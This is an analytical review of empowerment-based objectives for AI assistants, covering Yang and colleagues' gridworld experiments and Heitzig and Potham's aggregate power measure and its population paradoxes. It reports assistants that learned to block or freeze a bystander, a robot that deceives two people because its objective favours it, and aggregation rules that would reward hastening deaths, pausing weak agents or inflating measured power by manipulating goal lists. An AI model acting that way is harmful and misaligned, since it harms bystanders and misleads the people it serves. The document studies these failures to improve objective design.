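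In one grid, the assistant pushes a box that blocks the hallway the bystander needs. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without moving the box. In another grid, where the assistant can push boxes but not pull them, it helps the user less but harms the bystander about as much. A third assistant, which has no body and can move any box, also disempowers the bystander. When Yang and colleagues also let it freeze the bystander for four time steps, it learned to do so more and more often during training, even though its objective didn't refer to the bystander.

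They estimate each person's empowerment as follows:

1. Choose one of the person's possible first actions, and let everyone else act at random.
2. Let everybody act at random for the rest of a three-step horizon, and record the square where the person ends up.
3. Repeat this many times for each first action.
4. Calculate the mutual information between the first action and the final square, with every first action equally likely.

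Like the coin-toss version of the lamp, this estimator treats other people as noise. It also counts only a person's own position, so turning on a lamp without moving does not raise their score. Because the horizon is short, closing a corridor lowers a person's score only when they are within a few steps of it, so the estimate could miss much of the harm to bystanders farther away.

To see how often the problem occurs, Yang and colleagues first made 110 versions of the hallway grid by moving the goals and the key. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it kept the assistant from blocking the way with the box.

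The current version of the paper uses a wider range of randomly generated layouts. An assistant maximizing the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27–56% of layouts, depending on the test condition. An assistant based on goal inference did so in 49–96%. Knowing more about what the user wants therefore does not protect the bystander, and may make things worse.

These percentages don't measure how often an assistant would harm someone in a real home. The layout generator starts the user in a cramped position next to boxes, so the assistant has something to fix. It also ensures that the bystander can initially reach their goal. Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway only one person can use at a time.

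They also prove a condition under which harm is certain. Suppose an assistant takes η more actions than a reference assistant that reduce the bystander's empowerment to increase the user's. If each of these actions reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least δ bits, and the other differences in the assistant's behavior restore at most ε bits, the bystander's net loss is at least ηδ − ε. For example, ten extra blockages at 0.2 bits each, with at most 1.5 bits restored, leave the bystander with a net loss of at least 0.5 bits (own calculation). The proof mostly just adds up losses and gains, but it shows what a developer would need to measure before deployment.

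### Adding the bystander to the objective

Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the other 48%. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's reward fell compared with the original assistant. In one layout they show in detail, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

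Whether the user's loss is a failure depends on what the assistant is for. Yang and colleagues point out that accepting the loss may fit society's values better, but someone who bought an assistant for a disabled relative might reasonably object.

An assistant that maximizes the sum of both people's empowerment will harm a bystander only if the user gains more than the bystander loses. Suppose stepping aside gives each person 2 bits, while blocking the hallway gives the user 2.1 and the bystander 1. An assistant that counts only the user's empowerment blocks the hallway, but one that maximizes the sum steps aside, since 4 is more than 3.1. If blocking instead gives the user 3.5 bits and the bystander 0.6, the sum is 4.1, so the assistant that maximizes the sum also blocks the hallway. Under the worst-off rule, it would still step aside (own calculation). The hallway grids could test this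 difference.

Yang and colleagues call their objective "joint empowerment" and credit it to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020). But joint empowerment in that paper is the joint capacity defined above, not a sum of individual scores. It treats the agents as a single organism. For two people at one lamp, the joint capacity is 1 bit, while the sum of their individual scores can be 0 or 2 bits.

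Van der Heiden and colleagues do add up a different quantity, which they call transfer empowerment. It measures how much one agent's action could influence another agent's next action. For each agent, they sum it over all the agents that might influence that agent. Calculating it for every pair takes much more computation as the group grows, so they use joint capacity as a substitute that takes less.

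They add these measures to the ordinary reward for a task. In one test, three agents had to reach three different landmarks without colliding. With joint capacity in the reward, the success rate was 95.9%, compared with 80.5% for a standard training method, and the collision rate fell from 53.3% to 13.3%. In a driving simulator with three cars, collisions at junctions fell from 12.7% to 5.6%. These results support joint capacity as an aid to coordination. But all the agents in these tasks share one reward, so none can gain at another's expense, and the results provide little evidence about how to treat a user and a bystander whose interests differ.

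### What happens when the number of agents changes

Yang and colleagues always put two people in the grid, so their results can't distinguish the sum rule from the average rule. The assistant can't create or remove anyone. Freezing the bystander comes closest to removal, but it is temporary.

Their experiments change who is counted. The original assistant counts only the user, and the later one also counts the bystander, while the same two people stay in the grid. The comparison therefore measures how being excluded from the count can affect someone. But the developers decide whom to count, so the assistant cannot improve its score by excluding someone.

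No published experiment appears to let an empowerment-maximizing assistant choose how many agents there will be. The nearest work concerns crowding. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, report that empowerment is highest when the agents' freedom is balanced against the constraints they impose on one another. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, also studies density in swarms. Both works examine how groups organize themselves, not how many members an assistant should give them. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* leaves varying the population to future work.

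The strip of tiles would be enough for a first test. Suppose two people stand far apart with 1.58 bits each, and the assistant can place a third agent beside one of them. If we again score each agent while the others stand still, the newcomer has 1 bit and its neighbour loses 0.58 bits. The sum rises from 3.17 to 3.58, while the average falls from 1.58 to 1.19 and the minimum from 1.58 to 1 (own calculation). An assistant that maximises the sum would place the agent there, while one that maximises the average or the minimum would leave the tile empty.

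## Heitzig and Potham's measure of aggregate human power

Heitzig and Potham propose a measure between the sum rule, which ignores how options are distributed, and the worst-off rule, which ignores everyone except the weakest agent. In their measure, an extra bit counts for more when the person who gains it has few bits. They introduced it in 2025 and derived it from axioms a year later in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Both papers treat the set of people as fixed. If that set can grow, adding a person always lowers the measure, however powerful that person is.

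### Power as a number of attainable goals

Channel capacity ignores people's goals, so Heitzig and Potham measure power differently. Their assistant starts from a list of goals that someone might have, where each goal is a set of states of the world that would satisfy it. For each goal, the assistant estimates the person's capability C. This is the probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, reduced by a discount factor for each step of delay. Individual power is

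I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …),

with one term for each possible goal. A person who can attain any one of k goals immediately and with certainty has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so unreliable goals count for less. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, which makes a choice between two certain outcomes worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, is worth log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits. The channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases (own calculation).

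Capability also depends on how people actually behave, including their mistakes. Suppose the assistant can offer a menu of any length, and the person sometimes picks the wrong item. Each wrong item is less likely than the right one by a factor of e^β, where β measures how rational the person is. *A Fair Objective* gives the best length as about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 items and is worth 2.4 bits, while a menu of a hundred items is worth only 1.5 bits (own calculation). An assistant that maximized channel capacity would instead make the menu as long as possible.

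The two measures can therefore favour different actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, compared individual power, empowerment and a related quantity in random one-step environments. The scores were correlated, but the same state scored best only about half the time. The formula for combining people's scores works with either measure, so the examples below give each person a number of bits.

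### Adding up disempowerment

For n people with individual power I₁, …, Iₙ, aggregate power is

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ)).

The parameter ξ (xi) is positive and controls how strongly the measure favours people with little power. When ξ = 1, each term is 1 divided by the person's effective number of attainable goals. Someone with two attainable goals contributes 1/2 to the total, and someone with 1,024 contributes 1/1,024. The total measures disempowerment, so P is high when the total is small.

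If four people have 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits and ξ = 1, their contributions are 1/256, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, which sum to 0.332, so P is 1.59 bits. The weakest person accounts for 75% of the total and the strongest for about 1%. A small gain for the weakest person therefore raises P about 64 times as much as the same gain for the strongest (own calculation).

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper illustrates the exchange rates. If someone with many options loses one, the assistant would have to compensate by giving two more options to another person who has equally many, or five more to a person who has twice as many. If the first person has 100 options, the sum rule would require two more for another person with 100, or three more for a person with 200 (own calculation). The two rules therefore differ little for small changes among people with similar power, but the difference grows quickly as the gap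 between people widens.

### The axioms

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose this formula because it had properties they wanted. In *A Fair Objective*, they state those properties as axioms and prove that only formulas of this kind satisfy them:

- **Individualism and anonymity:** P depends only on how much power people have, and not on who has it.
- **Strict increase:** P varies continuously with each person's power and rises whenever anyone gains some.
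- **Independence:** If someone has the same power in two situations, that person's level of power doesn't affect which situation ranks higher.
- **Disempowerment focus:** Adding a person whose power approaches infinity doesn't change P.
- **Delay invariance:** Reducing all capabilities by the same factor, as an equal delay for everyone would, doesn't change the ranking of situations.
- **Inequality aversion:** Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, as long as the first person doesn't end up weaker than the second.
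- **Limited trade-off:** Some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up for.
- **Composition additivity:** If only one person exists and acts in two unconnected situations, P for the whole is the sum of P for the parts.

The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Anonymity, strict increase and independence imply that the assistant ranks situations by a sum of transformed powers, f(I₁) + … + f(Iₙ). This is a classical theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu. At this stage, f could be different for each population size.
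2. Disempowerment focus makes f the same for every population size. It also requires f(I) to approach zero as I grows.
3. Delay invariance restricts the shape of f. Multiplying every capability by the same factor subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, and only three kinds of function keep the ranking unchanged when this happens. One is a straight line, one is an exponential that rises ever faster, and one is the exponential −2^(−ξI), which rises ever more slowly towards zero. (Each can also be rescaled or shifted.)
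4. Inequality aversion leaves only −2^(−ξI), because the other two don't favour equal distributions. Limited trade-off also leaves only this one, because the other two have no upper limit.
5. Composition additivity requires the logarithm in front of the sum.

The straight line in step 3 would give the sum rule, which satisfies delay invariance but allows any loss to one person if somebody else gains enough.

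Step 4 is unnecessary because disempowerment focus already requires f to level off at zero, which rules out both the straight line and the rising exponential. Inequality aversion and limited trade-off therefore follow from the other axioms. A designer who rejected disempowerment focus would again need one of those two axioms, as well as another way to compare populations of different sizes, because no other axiom connects such populations.

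Delay invariance is also in tension with an assumption about goals. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to satisfy at least one of each person's possible goals, so that nobody has less than 0 bits. Everyone therefore always has a goal with a capability of exactly 1. No delay can then reduce all of a person's capabilities by the same factor, so the axiom, taken literally, never applies. The proof instead allows individual power to be any real number.

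Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the requirement and note that individual power can then fall to minus infinity. In the formula for P, one person at minus infinity would make the aggregate minus infinity too, regardless of everyone else's power. A powerless agent causes the same problem for the worst-off rule, in a less extreme form.

### A person's last bit of choice

Someone with 1 bit can choose between two goals. Taking that choice away leaves them with 0 bits and raises their contribution to the total from 2^(−ξ) to 1. The most that other people can offset is their own current contributions, since these can't fall below zero. If k others also have 1 bit each, those contributions add up to k × 2^(−ξ). The loss is therefore too large for any gain to offset when

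k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

This is Corollary 4.1 in *A Fair Objective*. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because it protects a person's last binary choice against a gain of any size to one other person.

With ξ = 1, however, the measure protects a person's last choice against gains to only one other person who also has two options (1 bit). If three people have two options each, their contributions add up to 1.5. If the assistant takes away one person's choice and gives the other two people five options each, the total falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, and P rises. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to 99 others with 1 bit each would require ξ to be at least 6.6, and protecting it against gains to a million others would require about 20 (own calculation).

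The protection is stronger when the others already have plenty of power, because they have less disempowerment left to remove. With ξ = 1, no gain to 512 people who have 10 bits each could make up for one person losing their last bit. In general, this holds for up to 2^(I − 1) people with I bits each (own calculation).

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much inequality aversion might seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights from Pattanaik and Suzumura (1996). The corollary gives weak people a very large weight, which isn't quite the same as giving them a right. People usually expect a right to hold however many others would benefit from violating it, but with any fixed ξ, a large enough group of others can outweigh a weak person's claim.

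### What a newcomer does to P

Suppose a person with I bits joins and nobody else gains or loses power. The newcomer adds 2^(−ξI) to the total, so aggregate power becomes

P − log₂ (1 + 2^(P − ξI)).

The logarithm is positive for every finite I, so every newcomer lowers P. More power makes the reduction smaller but never removes it.

Any measure P that satisfies strict increase and disempowerment focus falls when a person is added, unless that person helps others. This result doesn't depend on the exponential formula. As a newcomer's power grows, strict increase implies that P keeps rising, and disempowerment focus implies that P approaches the value it had before the newcomer arrived. P must therefore be below that value at every finite level of the newcomer's power.

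The next table shows the effect on the four people with 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits, for whom P is 1.59 when ξ = 1 (own calculation).

| Newcomer | Effect on the others | New P |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | none | 1.13, down |
| 3 bits | 8-bit person falls to 4 | 0.96, down |
| 3 bits | 2-bit person rises to 5 | 2.07, up |
| 1 bit | 2-bit person rises to 8 | 0.77, down |
| 20 bits | none | down by 0.000004 |

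A newcomer raises P only if they remove more disempowerment from others than they add. For example, a 3-bit newcomer who helps only the 2-bit person has to raise that person above 3 bits. Adding very capable people to a population that includes weak ones would by itself barely lower P, but adding anyone weak would lower it a lot. If ten adults have 20 bits each, P is 16.7, and adding a newborn with 0 bits lowers it to almost exactly 0 (own calculation). Scoring whole lifetimes, an alternative Heitzig and Potham describe in an appendix, would soften this effect.

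When n people have E bits each, the formula simplifies to

P = ξE − log₂ n.

Doubling the population therefore lowers P by one bit. With ξ = 1, everyone would need twice as many options to make up for it. One person with 17 bits ranks above ten people with 20 bits each, whose P is only 16.7 (own calculation). The sum, the average and the minimum all rank the ten people higher.

The preference for small populations is stronger when people divide a fixed stock of options. If n people share the 3,000 buttons from the earlier example and ξ = 1, P is log₂(3,000/n²), which is 11.55 for one person, 4.91 for ten and −1.74 for a hundred. Each doubling of the population now lowers P by two bits, one because each person has half as many options and one because there are twice as many people (own calculation).

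#### The empty population

The neutral level, at which an extra person makes no difference to P, is infinite, so removing anyone raises P as long as the others don't lose too much power. In the group of four, removing the 2-bit person raises P from 1.59 to 3.61. Removing the 8-bit person, who has the most power, raises P slightly, to 1.61, while the average would fall and the minimum would stay the same (own calculation).

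If nobody is left, the total inside the logarithm is zero and P is infinite. An empty population therefore ranks above every population with people in it. The 2025 version has no infinite values, but it ranks populations in the same way. Its reward for the assistant at each moment is

U = −(2^(−ξI₁) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ))^η,

where η (eta) is another positive parameter. The reward is zero for an empty population and negative for every other population, so the assistant can't do better than zero.

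This follows from making zero disempowerment the best possible score. Heitzig and Potham describe P as a measure of disempowerment with the sign reversed, and a world without people contains no disempowered people. Some philosophers use the same reasoning to say that a world without people is best because nobody in it suffers. Few people who want to empower humanity would accept this as a reason to have no humans. The result changes if the dead and unborn are still counted, because their lack of power is then disempowerment.

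#### Extra time

The assistant in *A Fair Objective* doesn't maximize P at a single moment. It combines P over all later times into a measure of long-term power, L. When the future is certain and a parameter for uncertainty equals 1, the formula is

L = −log₂ (2^(−ηP₀) + γ 2^(−ηP₁) + γ² 2^(−ηP₂) + …),

where P₀, P₁ and so on are the values of P at successive steps and γ is a discount factor below 1. The formula has the same form as the one for P, with moments in place of people. Heitzig and Potham also use a similar axiom, on which adding a final moment when everyone is all-powerful makes no difference.

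An additional time step therefore lowers L, just as an additional person lowers P. If P is 10 at every step, η = 1 and γ = 0.99, L is 10 for a future of one step and about 4 for a future of a hundred steps (own calculation). An assistant that could decide how long the modelled future lasts would have a reason to end it early.

A designer can avoid this by giving every possible future the same length. Heitzig and Potham do so in their analysis of a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. After the robot is destroyed, the model continues forever with a less powerful human, so the robot gains nothing by shortening the future.

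### Between the average and the minimum

As ξ grows, P behaves more and more like the worst-off rule. Let w be the power of the weakest person. The total inside the logarithm is at least 2^(−ξw), because that is the weakest person's contribution. It is at most n × 2^(−ξw), because nobody contributes more. Taking logarithms and dividing by ξ gives

w − (log₂ n)/ξ ≤ P/ξ ≤ w.

The gap between the two limits shrinks to zero as ξ increases, so P/ξ approaches w.

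A small change to the formula removes the penalty on numbers. We can replace the total inside the logarithm with a mean:

M = −log₂ [(2^(−ξI₁) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ)) / n] = P + log₂ n.

If everyone has E bits, M is ξE, however many people there are. M/ξ also approaches the minimum as ξ grows, and it approaches the ordinary average as ξ shrinks towards zero. The next table gives both quantities for the four people with 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits, whose average is 5 and minimum is 2 (own calculation).

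| ξ | P/ξ | M/ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −15.17 | 4.83 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 3.59 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 2.10 |

M/ξ is also the neutral level for the new formula. With ξ = 1, a newcomer raises M if they have more than 3.59 bits and lowers it if they have fewer.

The mean version satisfies all of the axioms except disempowerment focus. An all-powerful newcomer leaves the total unchanged but increases the number of people we divide it by, so M rises. In the group of four, M rises by log₂(5/4), or 0.32 bits.

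Suppose the assistant adds sixty people with 20 bits each to the group of four, whose own power doesn't change. The mean version, M, rises from 3.59 to 7.59 although nobody has helped the 2-bit person, while P stays almost the same (own calculation). An assistant maximizing M could therefore hide the weakness of a few people by adding many powerful ones. It could also remove weak people. Removing the 2-bit person from the original four raises M to 5.19, while removing the 8-bit person lowers it to 3.19. The mean version has the same problems as the average rule, but gives more weight to the weakest people.

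Any strictly increasing measure that satisfies disempowerment focus must penalize every newcomer. The plain minimum satisfies disempowerment focus and doesn't change when a newcomer has more power than the weakest person, but only because it isn't strictly increasing. A designer therefore has to choose between ignoring gains to most people, counting each new person as a loss, and allowing powerful newcomers to raise the score. For an assistant that might influence how many people there are, the last option seems the least dangerous, since it at least gives the assistant no reason to prefer an empty world. But the designer would still need a separate rule against removing people.

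### What Heitzig and Potham claim, and what they have tested

Heitzig and Potham don't recommend small populations. They sum over a given set of humans and don't analyse births or deaths, so the consequences for newcomers come from applying their formula beyond the case they analyse. Disempowerment focus is meant to stop the most powerful people from having much influence on the measure, and the proof uses it to make one formula work for any number of people.

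Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the question of population ethics. They wrote in 2025 that any other approach to alignment would face the same problems, and *A Fair Objective* calls these problems likely. It also mentions the difficulty of deciding who counts as human. Since the measure covers only humans, an assistant can't change P by creating thermostats or programs, unless it mistakes them for people.

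If the set of people is fixed, a designer can use P or M without changing the assistant's behaviour. The two then differ by a constant, log₂ n, which shifts long-term power by the same amount for every action. The assistant's choices depend only on differences between actions, so everything Heitzig and Potham show about an assistant serving a fixed group also holds for the mean version. The mean version would have served their purposes without making an empty population the best one.

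Most of their results concern one person. *A Fair Objective* has four formal results about the assistant's behaviour, on menus, confirmations, commitments and off-switches, and all four assume a single human. The experiment in the 2025 paper also has only one person, who is simulated and stands behind a locked door in a small gridworld. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing the person's goal. This is encouraging evidence for individual power as an objective, but with one person P is just ξI, so the experiment didn't test how the robot would balance one person's power against another's.

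Heitzig and Potham analyse some two-person cases on paper, including one where the robot divides a resource between the two people. If each person's power is proportional to their share, or grows more slowly than their share, the robot divides the resource equally. If power grows fast enough with the share, it doesn't. For example, if a share m of one unit gives a person m² bits of power, the robot gives the whole unit to one person. The measure is averse to inequality in power, so it doesn't guarantee an equal division of resources when dividing them would waste most of the power they could provide.

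In another case from the supplement to the 2025 paper, two people can each cooperate or defect, and the robot can influence what each expects the other to do. If both wrongly expect the other to defect, both cooperate, and each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If their expectations are correct, one person always succeeds and the other succeeds only a third of the time. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, P is −1.83 when both are mistaken and −3.32 when both are right, so the robot deceives them (own calculation from the paper's probabilities). The sum of their individual power also favours deception here, so the problem isn't specific to this way of aggregating power. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot for differences between how people expect others to behave and how those others do behave.

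Heitzig and Potham call for independent teams to look for failures in the whole approach, and they plan a companion paper on estimating the measures at scale and testing them empirically. Neither that paper nor any published reply to the aggregation formula seems to have appeared yet. *GSAI Seminar October 2025* (Lummis, 2025) announces a talk by Heitzig on the first version but contains only an abstract.

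The later work with Ruiz-Serra and Gavenčiak again considers a robot that empowers one human. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that individual power, or any measure they compare it with, is a safe objective by itself. They announce another manuscript about what an assistant would do if it maximized each of these measures, including how it could raise a person's measured power by manipulating the list of possible goals.

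## Who is counted: agents who are dead, unborn or left out

Heitzig and Potham's measure of aggregate human power (P) ranks an empty world first only if the calculation leaves out people who don't exist. A designer could instead count them at 0 bits each, which can change a death from an improvement into a large loss. This choice also affects the average and the minimum.

### Omitting someone or counting them at 0 bits

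Two people have 3 bits of empowerment each. In one case, one of them dies without affecting the other. In another, a child with 3 bits joins them. The table gives the value of each situation, with ξ = 1 for P (own calculation).

| Situation | Sum | Average | Minimum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people alive | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After a death, omitting the dead person | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After a death, counting the dead person at 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.17 |
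| Before the birth, counting the child at 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −0.32 |
| After the birth | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1.42 |

If the assistant leaves out the dead agent, the death doesn't change the average or the minimum, and P rises by one bit. If it counts the dead agent at 0, all three fall. For the birth, an assistant that ignored the child beforehand starts from the first row, so the average and minimum stay at 3 and P falls from 2 to 1.42. An assistant that already counted the child at 0 starts from the fourth row, and all three rise. Only the sum changes by the same amount either way, falling by 3 with the death and rising by 3 with the birth.

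An absent person counted at 0 affects the sum, the average and the minimum just as a living powerless agent would. In P, that person adds 1 to total disempowerment whatever the value of ξ, while a person who is left out adds nothing.

Even the sum depends on whether the dead person is counted if the designer sets a neutral level above zero. Subtracting a neutral level of 2 bits from each score gives the two people a total of 2 bits. After the death, the total is 1 bit if the assistant omits the dead person and −1 bit if it keeps them on the list (own calculation).

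Read literally, Heitzig and Potham's fixed set of humans still includes people who have died, but they do not necessarily count at 0 bits. In the 2025 version, a person with no influence has 0 bits if the outcome is certain, and −log₂ k bits if k outcomes are equally likely and ζ = 2. Suppose there is one dead person and one survivor, who can choose any of eight outcomes, and the assistant treats all eight choices as equally likely. Each of the dead person's possible goals then has a 1/8 chance of coming true, so the dead person has −3 bits and P is −3.02. If the survivor had no choice, both people would have 0 bits and P would be −1, so the assistant would prefer to remove the survivor's options (own calculation). A designer who wants the dead to count at 0 bits should therefore set that value by hand.

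### Living people with 0 bits

In the supplement to their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that could give someone a pill causing a permanent coma. A comatose person can attain only one goal, staying alive, and so has 0 bits of empowerment. If the person can attain 100 goals while awake and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at each step is below about one in a million.

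This caution depends on the person still being counted. Suppose the pill kills the person instead, and the robot doesn't count the dead. With ξ = 1, each step the person is awake adds about 1/100 to the total disempowerment and each step after death adds nothing, so the robot would do better if the person took the pill (own calculation).

The problem extends to anyone near death. In the online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell notes that an agent who is about to die has almost no empowerment. If one of the two people in the table is dying and has 0 bits, the average is 1.5, the minimum is 0 and P is −0.17. If the assistant doesn't count the dead, all three rise to 3 when that person dies, while the sum stays at 3. An assistant that maximizes the average, the minimum or P would therefore have a reason to hasten the death.

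Software agents can also be paused, and a paused program controls nothing until someone restarts it. If the assistant leaves paused programs out of the count, it can raise the average by pausing the weak ones, even if it is banned from deleting programs.

### A fixed list of possible agents

A designer could treat every absence alike by listing all the agents who might exist and counting the absent ones at 0 bits. The number of agents on the list is then fixed, so the average again ranks options the same way as the sum, and it rewards creating any agent with some empowerment.

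Under the worst-off rule, the score is the lowest empowerment of anyone on the list, so it stays at 0 until everyone on it exists. If the list has 1,000 people and one of them doesn't exist, an assistant that gives the other 999 20 bits of empowerment each scores the same as one that lets everyone die. If all 1,000 could exist at once with 0.01 bits each, the rule would rank that outcome above both.

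P changes more than the other measures. A person with I bits adds 2^(−ξI) to total disempowerment, instead of the 1 they would add if they did not exist. P therefore ranks options by the sum of 1 − 2^(−ξI) over everyone who exists. Nobody can contribute more than 1 to this sum, and with ξ = 1 a person with a single light switch (1 bit) contributes half of that. Twenty people with one switch each contribute exactly 10, so they rank slightly above ten people with 20 bits each, who contribute just under 10. Under the sum rule, it takes 201 people with one switch each to outrank those ten (own calculation). P ranked an empty world first when only existing people counted, but it now favours large groups of weakly empowered people even more than the sum rule does.

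Listing every possible agent is also hard. Every change to a program's settings gives another possible program, so a list of possible software agents has no natural end. As the list grows, the average approaches zero, however well the existing agents are doing. The sum can be computed without the list, because absent agents add nothing to it.

### Counting only people alive at the time of the decision

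The assistant could instead list everyone alive when it makes a decision and judge the whole future by that list. Anyone on the list who dies stays on it at 0 bits, and anyone born later is never added. For the two people in the table, a death is then a loss under all four rules, and a birth that doesn't affect them leaves all four values unchanged. The assistant therefore has no reason to kill anyone, or to create people for their own sake.

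This is a person-affecting view, on which one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended such a view in 1973, arguing that we should make people happy but have no duty to create happy people. To apply it, the assistant must use the same list of people for every future step of a plan. If the reward at each step covers only the people alive at that step, the assistant again omits the dead.

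But the list has to change eventually, or the assistant would go on serving a generation that no longer existed. Changing it makes the assistant's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose Ana and Ben have 8 bits each, and a child who will also have 8 bits is due next year. The assistant can use up a shared resource now, which raises Ana and Ben to 8.1 bits but leaves the child with 1. The child isn't on the list yet, so all four rules favour using up the resource. Next year the child is on the list, and the assistant can restore the resource, which lowers Ana and Ben to 7.1 bits and raises the child to 8. All four rules favour that too. Ana and Ben each end up with 0.9 bits less than if the assistant had left the resource alone, and the child is no better off (own calculation).

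An assistant that plans ahead can predict this. Its present list contains only Ana and Ben, who would keep their 8.1 bits if the child never existed. This gives the assistant a reason to prevent the birth, even though the view was meant to be neutral about births.

A rule that counts only a fixed list of agents also can't choose between possible newcomers. If a developer is about to launch either a program with 2 bits of empowerment or another with 8, neither is on the list, so the assistant is indifferent. Parfit called the human version the non-identity problem. Parents who wait before conceiving will have a different child, so not waiting doesn't make the child they do have worse off, even if that child is born into worse circumstances.

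A more flexible version counts only agents who exist in both of the outcomes being compared. Adding a child with 2 bits is then exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same child with 8 bits. But the child exists in both the 2-bit and 8-bit outcomes, so the rule counts the child when comparing them, and 8 bits is better. John Broome argues similarly in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that adding people can't simply be neutral, since two outcomes can't both be exactly as good as a third outcome if one is better than the other. An assistant that used this rule to compare options in pairs could reach different decisions depending on the order of the comparisons.

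### Counting everyone who ever lives

A rule could also count everyone who ever lives, including the dead and people not yet born, and omit only those who never exist. This works badly with scores taken at each moment, because everyone has 0 bits of empowerment before birth and after death.

If two people live through a hundred time steps with 3 bits each, the average is 3 throughout. If a third person lives through half of those steps, also with 3 bits, and counts as having 0 bits in the other half, the average is 3 in the first case and 2 in the second, or 2.5 overall. The third life therefore lowers the average, although that person had as much control as anyone else while alive. The minimum also falls, from 3 to 0 for half the time. P falls from 2 throughout to 1.42 while the third person is alive and −0.32 otherwise. Only the sum is higher with the third person (own calculation).

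### Momentary and lifetime power

Giving each person a single score for their whole life avoids this and also treats newborns better. Suppose two adults each have 10 bits a year for 80 years, while a child will have 0 bits a year for ten years and then 10 bits a year for seventy. When the child is born, the average momentary score falls by a third, from 10 to 6.67. The average lifetime total falls only from 800 to 767, and it would rise if the child had 12 bits a year as an adult (own calculation).

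With lifetime totals, the years after death add 0 whether or not the assistant counts them, so it no longer matters how the assistant treats the dead. People who never exist can still change the average, because each one the assistant counts enters it with a lifetime total of 0.

An appendix to *A Fair Objective* gives a different lifetime measure. It applies the formula for long-term power, L, to each person separately, using that person's own power at each step in place of P. The assistant then combines people's lifetime scores the same way P combines their momentary scores. The discount factor γ can differ between people, for instance to reflect life expectancy.

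Heitzig and Potham don't discuss infants there, and their formula helps infants less than a lifetime total would. It adds up disempowerment over time, so the weakest years have the most influence. With η = 1 and γ = 0.99, and leaving out the years after death, an adult with 10 bits for 80 years scores 4.2 and the child described above scores −3.3, so the 10-bit gap between them at birth shrinks only to 7.5 (own calculation).

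Under this formula, too, whether a longer life scores better depends on how the dead are treated. If the calculation stops at death, a person with 10 bits a year who dies after 40 years scores 5.0, while one who lives for 80 scores 4.2, because every extra year adds some disempowerment. If the years after death are counted at 0 bits, the shorter life scores −6.1 and the longer one scores −5.5, so the longer life is better (own calculation).

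#### A limit based on present power

Heitzig and Potham prefer to combine power across people first and then across time, for four mostly practical reasons. A measure of present power can be used to compare generations, or humanity with AI. It can also serve as a reward for reinforcement learning. Growth and climate economists commonly use this order. Finally, present and long-term power together can be used to limit what an assistant may do while it serves one person's goals.

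Under that limit, the assistant may take an action only if the expected future is at least as good as keeping aggregate power at its present level forever. Births and deaths can make this safeguard unworkable, though it is attractive for a fixed population. In the example with two people at 3 bits, the total disempowerment is 0.25. If the assistant doesn't count people until they are born, the birth of a child with 3 bits raises the total to 0.375. An action that leads to this birth at the next step then breaks the limit, unless everyone also gains enough power to compensate, such as 0.58 bits each from then on.

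Keeping the dead at 0 bits causes the opposite problem. Suppose one of the two people will die in 80 steps whatever the assistant does. With η = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the dead person's future disempowerment adds up to about 45, which exceeds the limit of 25. So no action is permissible, even if the assistant could give the survivor unlimited power (own calculation).

### What qualifies as an agent

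These remedies also require the assistant to recognize which things are agents. Cannell describes agency as fluid and hierarchical, with the two hemispheres of a brain as separate agents that usually work as one, and companies and other groups as agents too. Treating one person with 6 bits as two hemispheres with 3 bits each leaves the sum at 6 but halves the average and the minimum, and lowers P from 6 to 2 (own calculation).

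In a footnote to *A Fair Objective*, Heitzig and Potham mention that one could measure the collective power of every group of people and base P on those numbers. An assistant that added up the groups' bits would have a new reason to create powerless agents. Suppose people control separate things, so that a group's power is the sum of its members' power. Two people with 3 bits each form three groups, counting each person alone as a group, with 12 bits in total. Adding a person with no power doubles the total to 24, because each existing group is counted again with the powerless person added (own calculation).

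A designer could weight each candidate by the probability that it is an agent, instead of drawing a sharp line. This suits the sum rule fairly well. If a million heater controllers with 1 bit each have a weight of 0.01%, together they count for 100 bits, as much as five people with 20 bits each. Weighting suits P less well, because a powerless candidate with a weight of 1% adds 0.01 to the total disempowerment, slightly more than ten thousand people with 20 bits each (own calculation). Weights have no obvious place in the minimum, since a candidate either sets it or doesn't.

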